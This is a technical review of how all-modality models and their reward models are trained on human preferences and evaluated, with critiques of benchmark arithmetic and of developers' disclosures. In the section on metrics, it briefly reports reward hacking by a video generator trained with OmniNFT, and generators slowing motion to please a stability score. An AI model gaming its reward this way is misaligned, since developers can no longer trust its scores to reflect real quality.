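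The gains from language feedback were largest for image questions. On AIR-Bench, language feedback improved audio understanding by 0.10 points with DPO and 0.02 with PPO. Qwen2-Audio had already undergone DPO, which may have left less room for improvement. For video understanding, DPO with language feedback gained 0.28 on a five-point scale, but PPO gained only 0.04.

The image generation scores come from ImageReward and HPS v2, automatic reward models trained on human comparisons. They suggest an improvement, but people didn't compare images generated before training with those generated after.

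### The "5.83 times" claim

Ji and colleagues report that their method achieves an average "5.83 times improvement" over ordinary RLHF. The number appears to be an average of ratios, the gain with language feedback divided by the gain without it, so it doesn't mean that the models became almost six times better.

Such ratios become huge when the gain without language feedback is tiny. On the video benchmark, DPO gained 0.02 points without language feedback and 0.28 with it, a ratio of 14. For LLaVA-1.5-13B on MIA-Bench, the gain rose from 0.38 to 5.09, a ratio of about 13. On HPS v2, it rose from 0.37 to 0.43, a ratio of only 1.2. The ratio is meaningless in the three cases where training without language feedback lowered the score.

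Ji and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the average, and simple methods don't reproduce it. Without the three negative cases, the published scores give an average ratio of 5.0 for DPO and 2.1 for PPO. The median of all 15 usable ratios is about 2. Doubling the gain would still be a good result, but the scores in the table are a better guide to its practical value.

### What the experiments leave open

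The critiques may not be responsible for all of the gains. Both answers in each synthetic pair come from the model being trained, while many answers in the ordinary pairs for image questions come from other models, such as GPT-4o. A model may learn more from comparisons between its own answers than from comparisons between other models' answers. A fairer test would sample two answers from the model being trained, have annotators choose between them without writing anything, and train on the same number of pairs.

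Chameleon-7B wrote all the mixed answers in align-anything-200k, so the pairs made with and without language feedback came from the same model. Language feedback still did better. With DPO, it raised the score by 0.07, compared with 0.02 without it. With PPO, it raised the score by 0.15, while training without it lowered the score by 0.28. This supports the critiques as an explanation, but the differences are small and come from a single benchmark.

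Ji and colleagues also trained feedback models with 25%, 50% and 75% as many critiques as ordinary preference labels. DPO on the resulting synthetic pairs still beat DPO on the ordinary pairs. They conclude that a small amount of written feedback is more useful than a large number of labels. But they compare the number of annotations, not the time spent on them. A critique that lists faults and suggests corrections might take ten times as long as a choice between two answers, in which case 25% as many critiques would take longer than the labels.

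The experiments used five separate models, each for one or two tasks, because Ji and colleagues found no suitable open all-modality model to start from. The results therefore can't show whether training a model on feedback about images would improve or damage its speech. The experiments also left out video and audio generation, the two tasks with the lowest annotator agreement.

Extending the method to those tasks would require a generator that can act on a critique. Given the feedback "The hands skip a step," a language model can rewrite its instructions, but a video generator may change the rest of the clip and still skip the step.

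### Critiques in later reward models

More recent work uses written critiques mostly to train judges rather than to revise answers. SpeechJudge tests the benefit of this fairly directly. Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models on their human comparisons of speech to predict which clip sounds more natural. On 1,000 test pairs with unanimous labels, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 72.7%, and a generative model that explained its verdicts scored 77.2%. Combining ten judgements from the generative model raised its score to 79.4%.

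The generative model first learned to imitate explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on pairs where Gemini disagreed with the human label, which was treated as correct. The Bradley–Terry model didn't have this help, so the 4.5-point advantage doesn't isolate the value of writing explanations. Selecting pairs where Gemini and the annotators disagree may also concentrate labelling mistakes, since the annotators will be wrong about some of them.

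Writing a critique doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Jin and colleagues' generative reward model scored 60.2% on the seven Omni-RewardBench tasks that don't involve audio, with ties included, while their discriminative model averaged 64.8% on the same tasks. The generative model was trained on only 10,000 examples, about 3% of the data, and started from a different model, so this is not a fair test of whether critiques help. The generative model did improve on its starting model, which scored 55.8%. Its reward during training depended on whether its final verdict matched the label, and it had no human or AI explanations to imitate.

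Collections of written judgements about speech are growing. *SpeechLLM-as-Judges* introduced a set of 32,207 clips in several languages for training models to explain their assessments of speech quality. GSRM's judge extracts measurable features of the sound before reasoning about how natural it is. Tying a critique to such measurements could make it easier to check. For example, a developer can measure a pause that a judge marks as too long, but has nothing to measure if the judge only describes the voice as cold.

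## Evaluating all-modality models and their reward models

A developer who has trained an all-modality model with a reward model has to test both. They need to check whether the all-modality model can interpret a photo and a recording, reply in a suitable form, and produce words, pictures and sound that fit together. They also need to check whether the reward model gives higher scores to the answers people prefer.

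Text benchmarks leave large gaps in the evaluation of both all-modality models and their reward models. Jin and colleagues list 2,985 comparisons for RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, all between written answers to written prompts. A reward model could do well on it and still be unable to tell which of two videos shows a correctly tied bowline knot. RewardBench also supplies the answers, so it can't show what an all-modality model would produce. Even a text benchmark that made the model write its own answers would miss a drawing that contradicts the instructions, or a long paragraph where the user needed a diagram.

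### Questions that need sight and sound

In December 2024, Ji and colleagues released eval-anything, a benchmark for the model itself. Its understanding half has 164 items that combine text, sight and sound. Ten people answered every item, explained their reasoning and listed two keywords for what they saw and two for what they heard. GPT-4 grades a model's written answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with these human answers and keywords. GPT-4 doesn't receive the picture or the recording, so it depends on the annotators for information about them.

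Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts only text, scored 1.20, close to the minimum. This shows that a model can't do well from the wording of the questions alone. Models that could use pictures or sound, but not both, scored between 2.41 and 3.87. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could use both, scored 6.11. Some of its lead over the small open models probably comes from general ability, but that explains its lead over GPT-4o, which scored 3.87, less convincingly.

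### How eval-anything scores generated answers

The generation half combines three measurements.

- **Instruction following** uses 100 prompts for each modality and gives a score from 0 to 10. GPT-4 and GPT-4o grade text and images. For audio and video, other models answer multiple-choice questions about the output, and the score depends on how many they get right.
- **Modality selection** uses 100 open-ended instructions. For each one, 25 annotators voted for the combination of modalities they wanted, leaving out any that would add nothing important. A model's score is the share of votes for the combination it produced, divided by three if it produced text, a visual and audio together.
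- **Synergy** measures how well two parts of an answer fit together. A trained judge model scores each pair of modalities, and the published averages lie between 0 and 1.

If 20 of the 25 annotators want written steps, a drawing and a spoken explanation of the bowline, a model that produces all three gets 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27, for modality selection. GPT-4o's average of 0.266 therefore doesn't mean that only 27% of annotators agreed with its choices.

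The published averages fit the formula

score = ½ × α × [(T + V) × s_TV + (T + A) × s_TA + (V + A) × s_VA]

where α is modality selection, T, V and A are the instruction-following scores for text, visuals and audio, and each s is the synergy between two of them. For GPT-4o, this gives

½ × 0.266 × [(9.51 + 9.70) × 0.51 + (9.51 + 6.64) × 0.56 + (9.70 + 6.64) × 0.67] ≈ 3.96

A model that always produced all three modalities, matched every annotator's vote and got full marks for everything else would score 10.

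The formula contains only pairs of modalities, so it has no term for a text-only answer, even when text is all the user needs. It also multiplies results from different prompts, because one set tests instruction following and another tests selection and synergy. A model could follow precise instructions well on the first set and produce mismatched text and pictures on the second, and no single answer would show both results.

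### Why a text-only model beat Gemini

Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.08 for generation, slightly above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 3.05, although it can't produce images or audio. All seven models in the test wrote requests to the same external generators, FLUX.1-schnell for images and AudioLDM2-Large for audio, instead of generating the output themselves.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
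| Modality selection | 0.266 | 0.231 | 0.227 |
| Instruction following, text | 9.51 | 7.69 | 9.45 |
| Instruction following, image | 9.70 | 9.58 | 9.65 |
| Instruction following, audio | 6.64 | 5.15 | 6.76 |
| Synergy, text and image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Synergy, text and audio | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Synergy, image and audio | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Generation score | 3.96 | 3.08 | 3.05 |

The image scores are almost identical because the same generator produced all the images. Gemini followed instructions better than Llama in every modality but scored lower on synergy. With Llama's synergy scores, Gemini would have reached 3.49.

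Ji and colleagues repeated the test with other generators, and the ranking changed.

| Generators | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell (images), AudioLDM2-Large (audio) | 3.96 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| CogVideoX-2B (video), AudioLDM2-Large (audio) | 2.33 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (images), AudioLDM-Small (audio) | 3.98 | 3.37 | 2.70 |

GPT-4o has the highest score of the three in two rows and the lowest in the other. Its score dropped to 2.33 almost entirely because modality selection fell from 0.266 to 0.163 when video replaced images. The bracketed part of the formula fell by only 4%.

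Weak generators also hurt the scores of better language models more. With the smaller audio generator, GPT-4o's score for following audio instructions fell from 6.64 to 5.02, while Llama's rose slightly, from 5.15 to 5.21. According to Ji and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini write more detailed requests, often specifying the order of events, and a weak generator can't follow them. A detailed request for footsteps, then a door, then rain may produce a worse clip than a simple one.

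These results are for pipelines. The scores would be more informative about an all-modality model that generated its own pictures and sound, because the model itself would have produced any faults in them.

### The synergy judge

The judge that measures synergy was trained on 5,000 human preference pairs and agrees with annotators 66.4% of the time. Another annotator might agree about as often, since people agreed on only 62.7% of mixed text-and-image answers in align-anything-200k. Still, this agreement rate is too low to make the 0.03-point gap between Llama and Gemini meaningful.

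The judge that scores synergy between text and image may favor the look of certain generators, perhaps those that supplied its training data. When the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 replaced FLUX.1-schnell, the synergy score rose for all seven models. GPT-4o's rose from 0.51 to 0.70, even though its score for following image instructions fell from 9.70 to 6.77. If a generator draws the wrong things, its pictures should match the text less well.

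Synergy also doesn't require a correct answer. Under the guidelines, annotators score factually wrong outputs on how well the parts correspond, up to 4 points out of 5. Written steps and a drawing that both leave out the same part of a bowline could score well. The printed scale gives 5 points to parts that contradict each other and 1 point to parts that complement each other, even though 5 is the best score according to its notes. This is probably a printing error, but anyone who reuses the guidelines would need to correct it.

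### Testing reward models on nine tasks

Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests the reward model instead, with 3,725 comparisons in nine tasks.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on comparisons with a clear winner. The middle column averages the results of every model that could attempt the task, up to 35. Only six models accepted sound, so the last column shows their results separately.

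| Task | All models able to do the task | Six models that accept sound |
|---|---|---|
| T2T | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| TV2T | 73.8 | 75.8 |
| TI2T | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| T2V | 66.6 | 65.9 |
| TA2T | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| T2I | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| T23D | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| TI2I | 58.1 | 61.9 |
| T2A | 52.6 | 52.6 |

The gap between text and generated audio is 26 points in the published averages, but 30 points when the same six models are compared on both. Their average on audio is hardly better than guessing, and the best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 60.9%. All the audio clips came from Tango, so the result may not hold for speech or music.

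A text benchmark would also hide large differences between judges. Three models had exactly the same accuracy on text.

| Judge | T2T | T2I | T2V | T23D | TI2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.3 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 73.9 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-R1V 38B | 88.3 | 55.1 | 57.9 | 45.8 | 52.7 |

A developer who chose between these models by their text scores could pick Skywork-R1V, which judged 3D objects slightly worse than chance. The developer could also reject HPSv2, a small model that scores how well an image suits a prompt. It got 49.2% on text but 73.7% on image generation, the highest result of the 35. It had some advantage there because many of the benchmark's images come from HPDv2, the dataset it was trained on.

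The overall scores are not directly comparable, because each is an average over only the tasks that the model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads with 76.7%, against 73.1% for GPT-4o, but Claude's average excludes both audio tasks. GPT-4o averaged 76.3% on the seven tasks that both models attempted, so lacking audio support can improve a model's rank.

Jin and colleagues also ranked ten models on their benchmark and on VL-RewardBench. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.46, and they attribute this low correlation to their benchmark's extra modalities and free-form criteria. That is plausible, but with only ten models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.85. If the ranking used the overall averages, some of the disagreement would also come from models skipping the hardest tasks.

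### A different benchmark with the same name

*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, describes an unrelated benchmark of 1,375 comparisons. Every prompt combines text, sound and a picture or video, whereas no prompt in the benchmark by Jin and colleagues combines sound with a picture. Both answers in each comparison are text, so the ACL benchmark can't test how well a model judges generated images, video or audio.

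The benchmark's questions come from four existing datasets, and most have known correct answers. In one example, a judge has to work out from a photo and a recording that someone is pulling a window, not a door. AI models that were given the correct answers proposed the rankings, and people checked them. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a judge can recognize a correct answer, and hardly tests whether it can tell which of two correct answers people would prefer.

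Chan and colleagues prompt general-purpose models to compare the two answers, an approach they note is also used in *Judge Anything* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 83.8%. GPT-4o could not use the recordings in this test, so it relied on another model's written descriptions. It reached 81.9% with descriptions from the small open model Qwen2-Audio and 83.1% with better ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that receives only text descriptions of sound can thus nearly match one that receives the audio, at least when choosing between written answers.

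That result would be more impressive if the questions depended heavily on the sound. The next table shows percentage accuracy with one type of input switched off, averaged over both answer orders.

| Judge | All inputs | Without sound | Without pictures or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 |
| Qwen-Omni-7B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
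| Qwen-Omni-3B | 70.7 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 69.9 | 67.3 | 66.8 |

Chan and colleagues conclude that the best performance requires all the modalities. Their figures support this, but the losses are small, at 1 to 3 points of accuracy without sound and 3 to 10 without pictures or video. The judges may be using text-only shortcuts, or learning about the missing input from the answers, which often describe the recording or photo. Removing both inputs at once would show how well the judges do from the text alone. In eval-anything, by contrast, a model must write its own answer, and the text-only model scored close to the minimum.

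The judges' mistakes show that a model can accept sound without using it well. In one video, a woman stands on a rock in the water, and the recording contains constant splashing. Qwen-Omni-7B compared two answers about whether the water makes a sound and chose the one that said no, because that answer discussed the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash made a subtler mistake with a video of a man and a puppy at the beach. It correctly identified the waves and a woman's voice, but decided that the sound didn't match the video because no woman was visible, even though she could have been behind the camera.

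A judge's accuracy also depends on the order of the answers and on whether it compares them directly or scores them separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 86.2% accurate with the answers in one order and 81.5% with them reversed. When it scored each answer separately, it gave the better one a higher score in only 71.9% of pairs. Part of that drop comes from ties, which count as mistakes. But separate scoring is closer to what many reinforcement learning methods need, so accuracy on direct comparisons may overstate how useful a judge would be in training.

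To test whether the benchmark predicts practical value, the team had MiniCPM-o 2.6 write up to 16 answers to each question and used different judges to pick one. Judges with higher benchmark scores generally picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.94 on OmniBench and 0.72 on DailyOmni. DailyOmni is the fairer test because a fifth of the benchmark's questions came from OmniBench. Neither test involved generated media or training a model on the judge's scores.

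### Image benchmarks and newer judges

Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores reflect models from that period. Results on *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test of judging written answers about images, cover a longer period because researchers have since used it on a newer model. The benchmark contains 5,211 comparisons on general questions, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The best judges when it was published, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%.

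In their 2026 paper on MSRL, Wang and colleagues report 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The improvement is real but smaller than these two numbers suggest, because the newer paper averages the categories differently. Averaging Gemini 1.5 Pro's category scores in the same way gives 78.0%. (The paper prints 63.0%, which doesn't match its own category scores.)

The design of Yasunaga and colleagues' benchmark also limits what a high score means. Only about one in eight comparisons tests whether a judge can pick the answer people prefer when both are correct or both are wrong. Nearly all the others have one correct answer. In half of the safety comparisons, the question could prompt a prejudiced guess, such as whether the person in a photo is rich or poor. The preferred answer to these is always "unclear", so a judge could get full marks on them by always choosing it, without looking at the photos.

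This affects some of the evidence that safety preferences carry over from text. Wang and colleagues list safety scores of 74.8% for GPT-4o and 94.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, identical to the scores that Jin and colleagues reproduce for the bias questions alone. On the other safety questions, which ask whether a meme is hateful, the two models scored only 58.8% and 58.2%. MSRL's improvement in safety therefore probably concerns bias questions, which a judge can answer by being cautious, and may not extend to recognizing hateful memes.

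VL-RewardBench separates questions of taste from questions of fact more clearly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | General instructions | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| MSRL, 8 billion parameters | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro is far better than GPT-4o at judging answers for reasoning and hallucination, where a judge can work out which answer is right. On general instructions, it is only a few points above guessing, and a much smaller model trained on preference pairs beats it by 21 points. General ability doesn't seem to replace preference data for these questions. However, the small model's training pairs may resemble the benchmark's labels, so some of its lead may come from learning one set of annotators' preferences.

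Newer judges still have trouble with close comparisons of generated media. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, agreed with people on only 60% of close pairs of videos with sound. The 52.6% that older models averaged on generated audio doesn't represent current judges, but strong results on image questions don't establish that the problem is solved.

### What happens when metrics replace preferences

Developers can avoid human comparisons by training a generator on automatic metrics, each of which measures one quality. Huang and colleagues tested such metrics for video with sound and found that they agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. On easy pairs, the best combination of seven metrics matched people's choices 67.0% of the time. On clips from five newer commercial generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the figure fell to 52.4%, and the audio quality metric alone reached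 only 44.0%. The metrics can apparently detect a badly made clip but are of little help in choosing between two good ones.

An earlier method, OmniNFT, uses metrics of this kind as reinforcement learning rewards for picture quality, sound quality, the match between sound and prompt, and synchronization. Huang and colleagues kept OmniNFT's training framework and generator, LTX-2, but replaced the reward with VA-Judger, their judge trained on human comparisons. They also tried Qwen3-Omni, the model they had built VA-Judger from, as the reward without preference training. Twenty adults then compared clips from three of the four versions on 200 prompts.

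| Version of LTX-2 | Visual quality | Match between prompt and video | Synchronization error (lower is better) | Chosen by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.248 | 0.303 | 0.430 | 10.1 |
| Trained with Qwen3-Omni | 2.908 | 0.272 | 0.335 | – |
| Trained with separate metrics (OmniNFT) | 3.727 | 0.279 | 0.226 | 27.6 |
| Trained with VA-Judger | 3.942 | 0.310 | 0.592 | 62.3 |

The separate metrics helped, since people chose OmniNFT's clips almost three times as often as the original model's. But a clip can have sharp pictures, clean sound and good timing without showing what the user asked for. OmniNFT's videos matched the prompt less well than before training, even though the qualities it was rewarded for improved. In one example, the prompt asks for a rabbit that freezes at a distant noise, thumps a foot and then darts away. The version trained with VA-Judger showed both the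 pause and the sprint, while the other versions left them out or got the sequence wrong.

Training with Qwen3-Omni, which also judges picture and sound together, gave mixed results. The match between prompt and video fell on the measure in the table but rose on two others. The version trained with VA-Judger did better on all three, which suggests that VA-Judger's extra training helped, though people didn't compare clips from the Qwen3-Omni version.

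On synchronization, OmniNFT had the lowest error, while VA-Judger's version did worse than the original model. Huang and colleagues consider OmniNFT's result consistent with reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without a matching improvement in quality, because its reward includes that metric. This explains OmniNFT's low error but not why VA-Judger's version did worse. The metric may be at fault, since a synchronization metric agreed with people on only 52.5% of pairs. The sound may also have drifted out of step, and viewers may have accepted this because the clip was better overall. An overall choice between clips can't distinguish these explanations, so the developers would have to ask viewers about synchronization separately.

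## How released all-modality models use preference data

Developers of released models also choose between human comparisons and automatic scores, and their technical reports partly describe their choices. Most of these models produce only some of the output modalities of a full all-modality model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni produces text, Alibaba's Qwen omni models produce text and speech, and Kandinsky 6.0 Video and Seedance 1.5 pro produce video with sound.

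### Nemotron 3 Nano Omni

NVIDIA released this model in April 2026 with its weights and part of its training data. The company first trained it to imitate example answers, then put it through five more stages:

1. Preference optimization on questions about visual material
2. Reinforcement learning on text
3. Reinforcement learning on images
4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of images, video, audio and text
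5. Reinforcement learning on text again

NVIDIA calls the first stage preference optimization, but its labels reflect correctness rather than anyone's preferences. NVIDIA generated several answers to each question and marked each one right or wrong. If a photo shows a rope with two loops and the question is how many there are, "Two" becomes a positive example and "Three" a negative one. A correct answer counts as positive whether it is clear or rambling. Training combines DPO, which compares answers, with a second loss that treats each answer as good or bad on its own.

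Labels of this kind suit hallucination, the main weakness of text-trained reward models, because whether an answer is correct usually depends on the picture.

NVIDIA trained the model on human preferences in the two text stages, which mix RLHF with tasks that a program can check. In these stages, it reused data from its text-only models and trained only the language model. NVIDIA doesn't mention RLHF in any other stage, so anything the model learns about tone or length has to carry over from text to answers about photos and recordings. Experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that much of it can, because the answers are text in both cases.

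The image stage uses about 74,000 questions on charts, mathematics, games, photos and screenshots. A program checks the answers by matching text, comparing formulas, reading the letter chosen in multiple-choice questions or measuring how far a click landed from its target. The mixed stage has about 120,000 prompts, including 17,600 about video with sound and 8,000 about audio alone. Multiple-choice questions, text matching and mathematical rules make up 91% of its checks. For speech recognition, the reward is 1 minus the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so one mistake in a 20-word sentence gives 0.95.

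Both stages also include questions that the evidence can't answer, about 4,000 of them in the mixed stage, to teach the model to decline. A model relying on a text-only shortcut would tend to answer them anyway, so they discourage shortcuts in much the same way as swapped images do.

NVIDIA compares the finished model with other models, not with versions that skipped a stage, so the results can't show how much the preference stage contributed. They do suggest that ending training with text didn't fully preserve the model's text abilities. On AIME25, a mathematics test, the model scored 82.1, while the text-only model it was built from scored 89.1. It did better than the text-only model on IFBench, which tests instruction following, scoring 74.2 against 71.5.

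### Speech in the Qwen models

Qwen's omni models have two main parts. The Thinker takes in text, images, audio and video and writes an answer, and the Talker produces the speech.

According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the Thinker at first answered spoken questions worse than written ones. The Qwen team had it answer the written version of each question, then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken version. This transfers the quality of text answers to audio input without audio preference labels. But the method relies on answers that read well also sounding good, which the study by Cho and colleagues gives reason to doubt. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards the Thinker for keeping to one language, a consistent persona and the user's instructions during long conversations.

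The team built preference pairs in several languages from human annotations and used them to train the Talker with DPO. They also used rule-based rewards, and the overall approach is consistent with the research.

*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), published five months later, instead describes aligning the Thinker with human preferences and then using it to supply the reward for the Talker. The paper doesn't explain whether those preferences concern text or speech, or whether the Thinker judges the sound of the voice or only the words. A judge trained only on text might reward clear wording and miss a flat tone. The approach is more plausible if the Thinker was also trained on comparisons of speech, as the judges in SpeechJudge were.

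### Video with sound

*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes an open model that generates five-second clips. Kandinsky Lab, its developer, adapted OmniNFT, which uses separate metrics as rewards, and combined eight automatic scores.

| Group of scores | What they assess | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Quality of the frames and the video | 2.5 |
| Sound | Sound quality, match with the prompt, correct words | 2.0 |
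| Picture and sound together | Timing, match between picture and sound, lip movement | 2.75 |

For each prompt, the larger version of the generator makes ten clips, and training uses each score only relative to the average for those ten. Picture scores adjust the part of the network that makes the picture, sound scores adjust the part that makes the sound, and joint scores adjust both.

Some human judgement reaches the generator indirectly. One of the picture scores comes from HPSv3, a reward model that Ma and colleagues trained on human comparisons of images, so preferences about still images help to train a video model. Experts also selected the clips for an earlier stage of training, judging their look, sound clarity and lip movements. This selection requires no preference pairs, but it gives the generator only good clips to copy and no examples of its own faults.

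To test whether people noticed the improvement, annotators compared clips from before and after reinforcement learning. On speech-focused prompts, they preferred the later version's synchronization in 41% of comparisons and the earlier version's in 17%, with the rest tied. The rewards therefore improved timing enough for people to notice, which Huang and colleagues' results for OmniNFT had left in doubt.

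The reinforcement learning used only text prompts, but annotators also preferred the later version when the input included an image. This fits what Jin and colleagues found in reward models, where the type of output mattered more than the type of input.

*JavisDiT++* (2026) describes another generator of video with sound, trained with DPO on about 25,000 preference pairs. Automatic reward models rank the clips on picture, sound and how well the two match, so again no people choose between clips. The candidates include real recordings as well as generated clips, so the generator might learn general signs of a real recording instead of what makes one soundtrack fit better than another.

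### What developers don't disclose

ByteDance's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a closed generator and reveals much less about its training. ByteDance used RLHF to improve motion, visual appearance and sound. It reports that its RLHF system became almost three times as fast, but not how many comparisons it used, who made them or whether the annotators watched the clips with sound. It is also unclear whether there was one reward model or several, because the report uses both the singular and the plural. The report describes the evaluation in far more detail. Film directors helped to write the criteria, and specialists in film and design scored the clips.

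| Model | Human preferences | Automatic checks or scores | Neither, or not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Text tasks | Questions about images, video and audio; speech recognition | Tone and style of answers about images, video and audio |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Speech | Rules for speech | How the team rewards answers about images and video |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | The Thinker, with no modality specified | Results of multi-step tasks; the Thinker's reward for speech | What the Thinker assesses in speech |
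| Kandinsky 6.0 Video | Images, through HPSv3 | Picture, sound and the match between them | Reinforcement learning on prompts that include an image |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | Motion, appearance and sound | Not explained | Whether the reward covers synchronization |

The Qwen team reports using more than 20 million hours of speech for the first stage of the Talker in Qwen3.5-Omni, but doesn't report the number of preference pairs, the instructions given to annotators or their agreement rate. Even NVIDIA, which is relatively open, doesn't report the number of pairs in its preference stage or the share of RLHF in its text stages.

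These companies may have large private collections of preference data. An outside researcher can't tell whether Qwen's speech improved because of a few thousand careful comparisons or several million quick ones, and so can't estimate how much data another developer would need.

### One reward model or several

Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an early example of separate rewards. MiMo-VL answers questions about text and images, and its training mixes checkable tasks with RLHF. A reward router identifies the type of task and sends the answer to the matching check or reward model. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed such designs before building BaseReward, report that MiMo-VL has one reward model for text-only questions and another for multimodal tasks. They also describe GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which uses different rewards for different subject areas, and Seed1.5-VL, whose generative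 reward model compares each answer with a reference answer.

Separate reward models might seem to need a common scale, but the training method removes that problem. MiMo-VL's training samples several answers to the same prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose a check scores four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. A reward model that scores another four answers 12, 10, 10 and 12 produces the same advantages, so the check and the reward model can be used in the same training run.

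Zhang and colleagues' tests also favored a separate reward model for text. But a single reward model is simpler to maintain and can apply what it learns in one modality to another, as Jin and colleagues' model did with audio.

Routing works less well when one answer contains several modalities, because judges that each receive one part can't check whether the parts agree. Someone also has to decide how much each score counts; Kandinsky Lab set eight weights by hand and included scores that compare picture and sound directly. Huang and colleagues prefer a single judge for the whole clip, because the picture affects whether a sound seems plausible. For example, a heavy thud suits a hammer hitting a plank but not a hand tightening a rope. Even so, Kandinsky and JavisDiT++ both rely on separate scores.

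### When a check can replace a preference

An automatic check can replace human comparisons if a program can reliably recognize an acceptable answer, as it can for counting loops in a photo, locating a button or transcribing a recording. NVIDIA's use of checks for these tasks is therefore reasonable, and probably better than asking annotators which answer they like, since a confidently stated mistake can persuade people.

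A correctness check stops being useful for training once all the answers pass. If a model produces ten recordings of "Now pull the knot tight" and a speech recognizer transcribes every one correctly, they all get the same score. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing about which voice sounds patient and which sounds bored. NVIDIA removes questions that its model usually answers correctly, since training on them does little to improve correctness. Human preferences would still help with those questions, because the answers may differ in clarity.

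Many generation tasks have no single correct output. Peng and Zhang (2026) make this argument in *HarmoniDPO* about adding sound to silent video. Several soundtracks may suit the same clip, so training a model to reproduce the original recording can penalize another that people would like just as much. The original recording may also be noisy. Comparing two generated soundtracks doesn't require a correct one.

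Motion poses a similar problem. According to *Seedance 1.5 pro*, several leading generators slow movement down to make it look more stable, which makes the video less lively. A stability score would reward this. The generator that Xu and colleagues trained similarly lost movement.

Developers can combine checks to block some of these tricks. Kandinsky's lip movement reward, for example, depends partly on whether the speech is intelligible:

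reward = lip-sync score × (0.5 + 0.5 × max(0, 1 − word error rate))

The formula leaves a clip's lip-sync score unchanged if the words are perfect and halves it if they are completely garbled. This discourages the generator from matching lips to garbled speech, but the formula has no term for the warmth or emotion of the voice.

The checks made the speech more accurate. Reinforcement learning lowered the larger Kandinsky model's word error rate by 47% on one set of prompts, from 0.235 to 0.124. The recognizer that measured this was also part of the reward, so the figure may overstate the improvement. On a public set of sentences, the rate fell by 28%, from 0.251 to 0.180.

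Such measures may be a poor guide to which model people prefer, as a comparison with LTX 2.5, another generator, shows. Annotators preferred Kandinsky's speech, even though LTX 2.5 had the lower word error rate with a different recognizer (0.099 against 0.117). On synchronization, annotators leaned toward LTX 2.5, although many comparisons were ties and Kandinsky had the lower measured error (0.396 against 0.521). Some other automatic scores, including one for speech quality, matched the annotators' preferences, and the automatic and human tests may have used different prompts.

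Kandinsky's training rewarded good synchronization scores, which may explain its advantage on that measure. Annotators also judged its synchronization better after reinforcement learning than before. A metric can therefore help a developer correct a fault in one model but still be a poor way to choose between two models in which that fault is already largely corrected.
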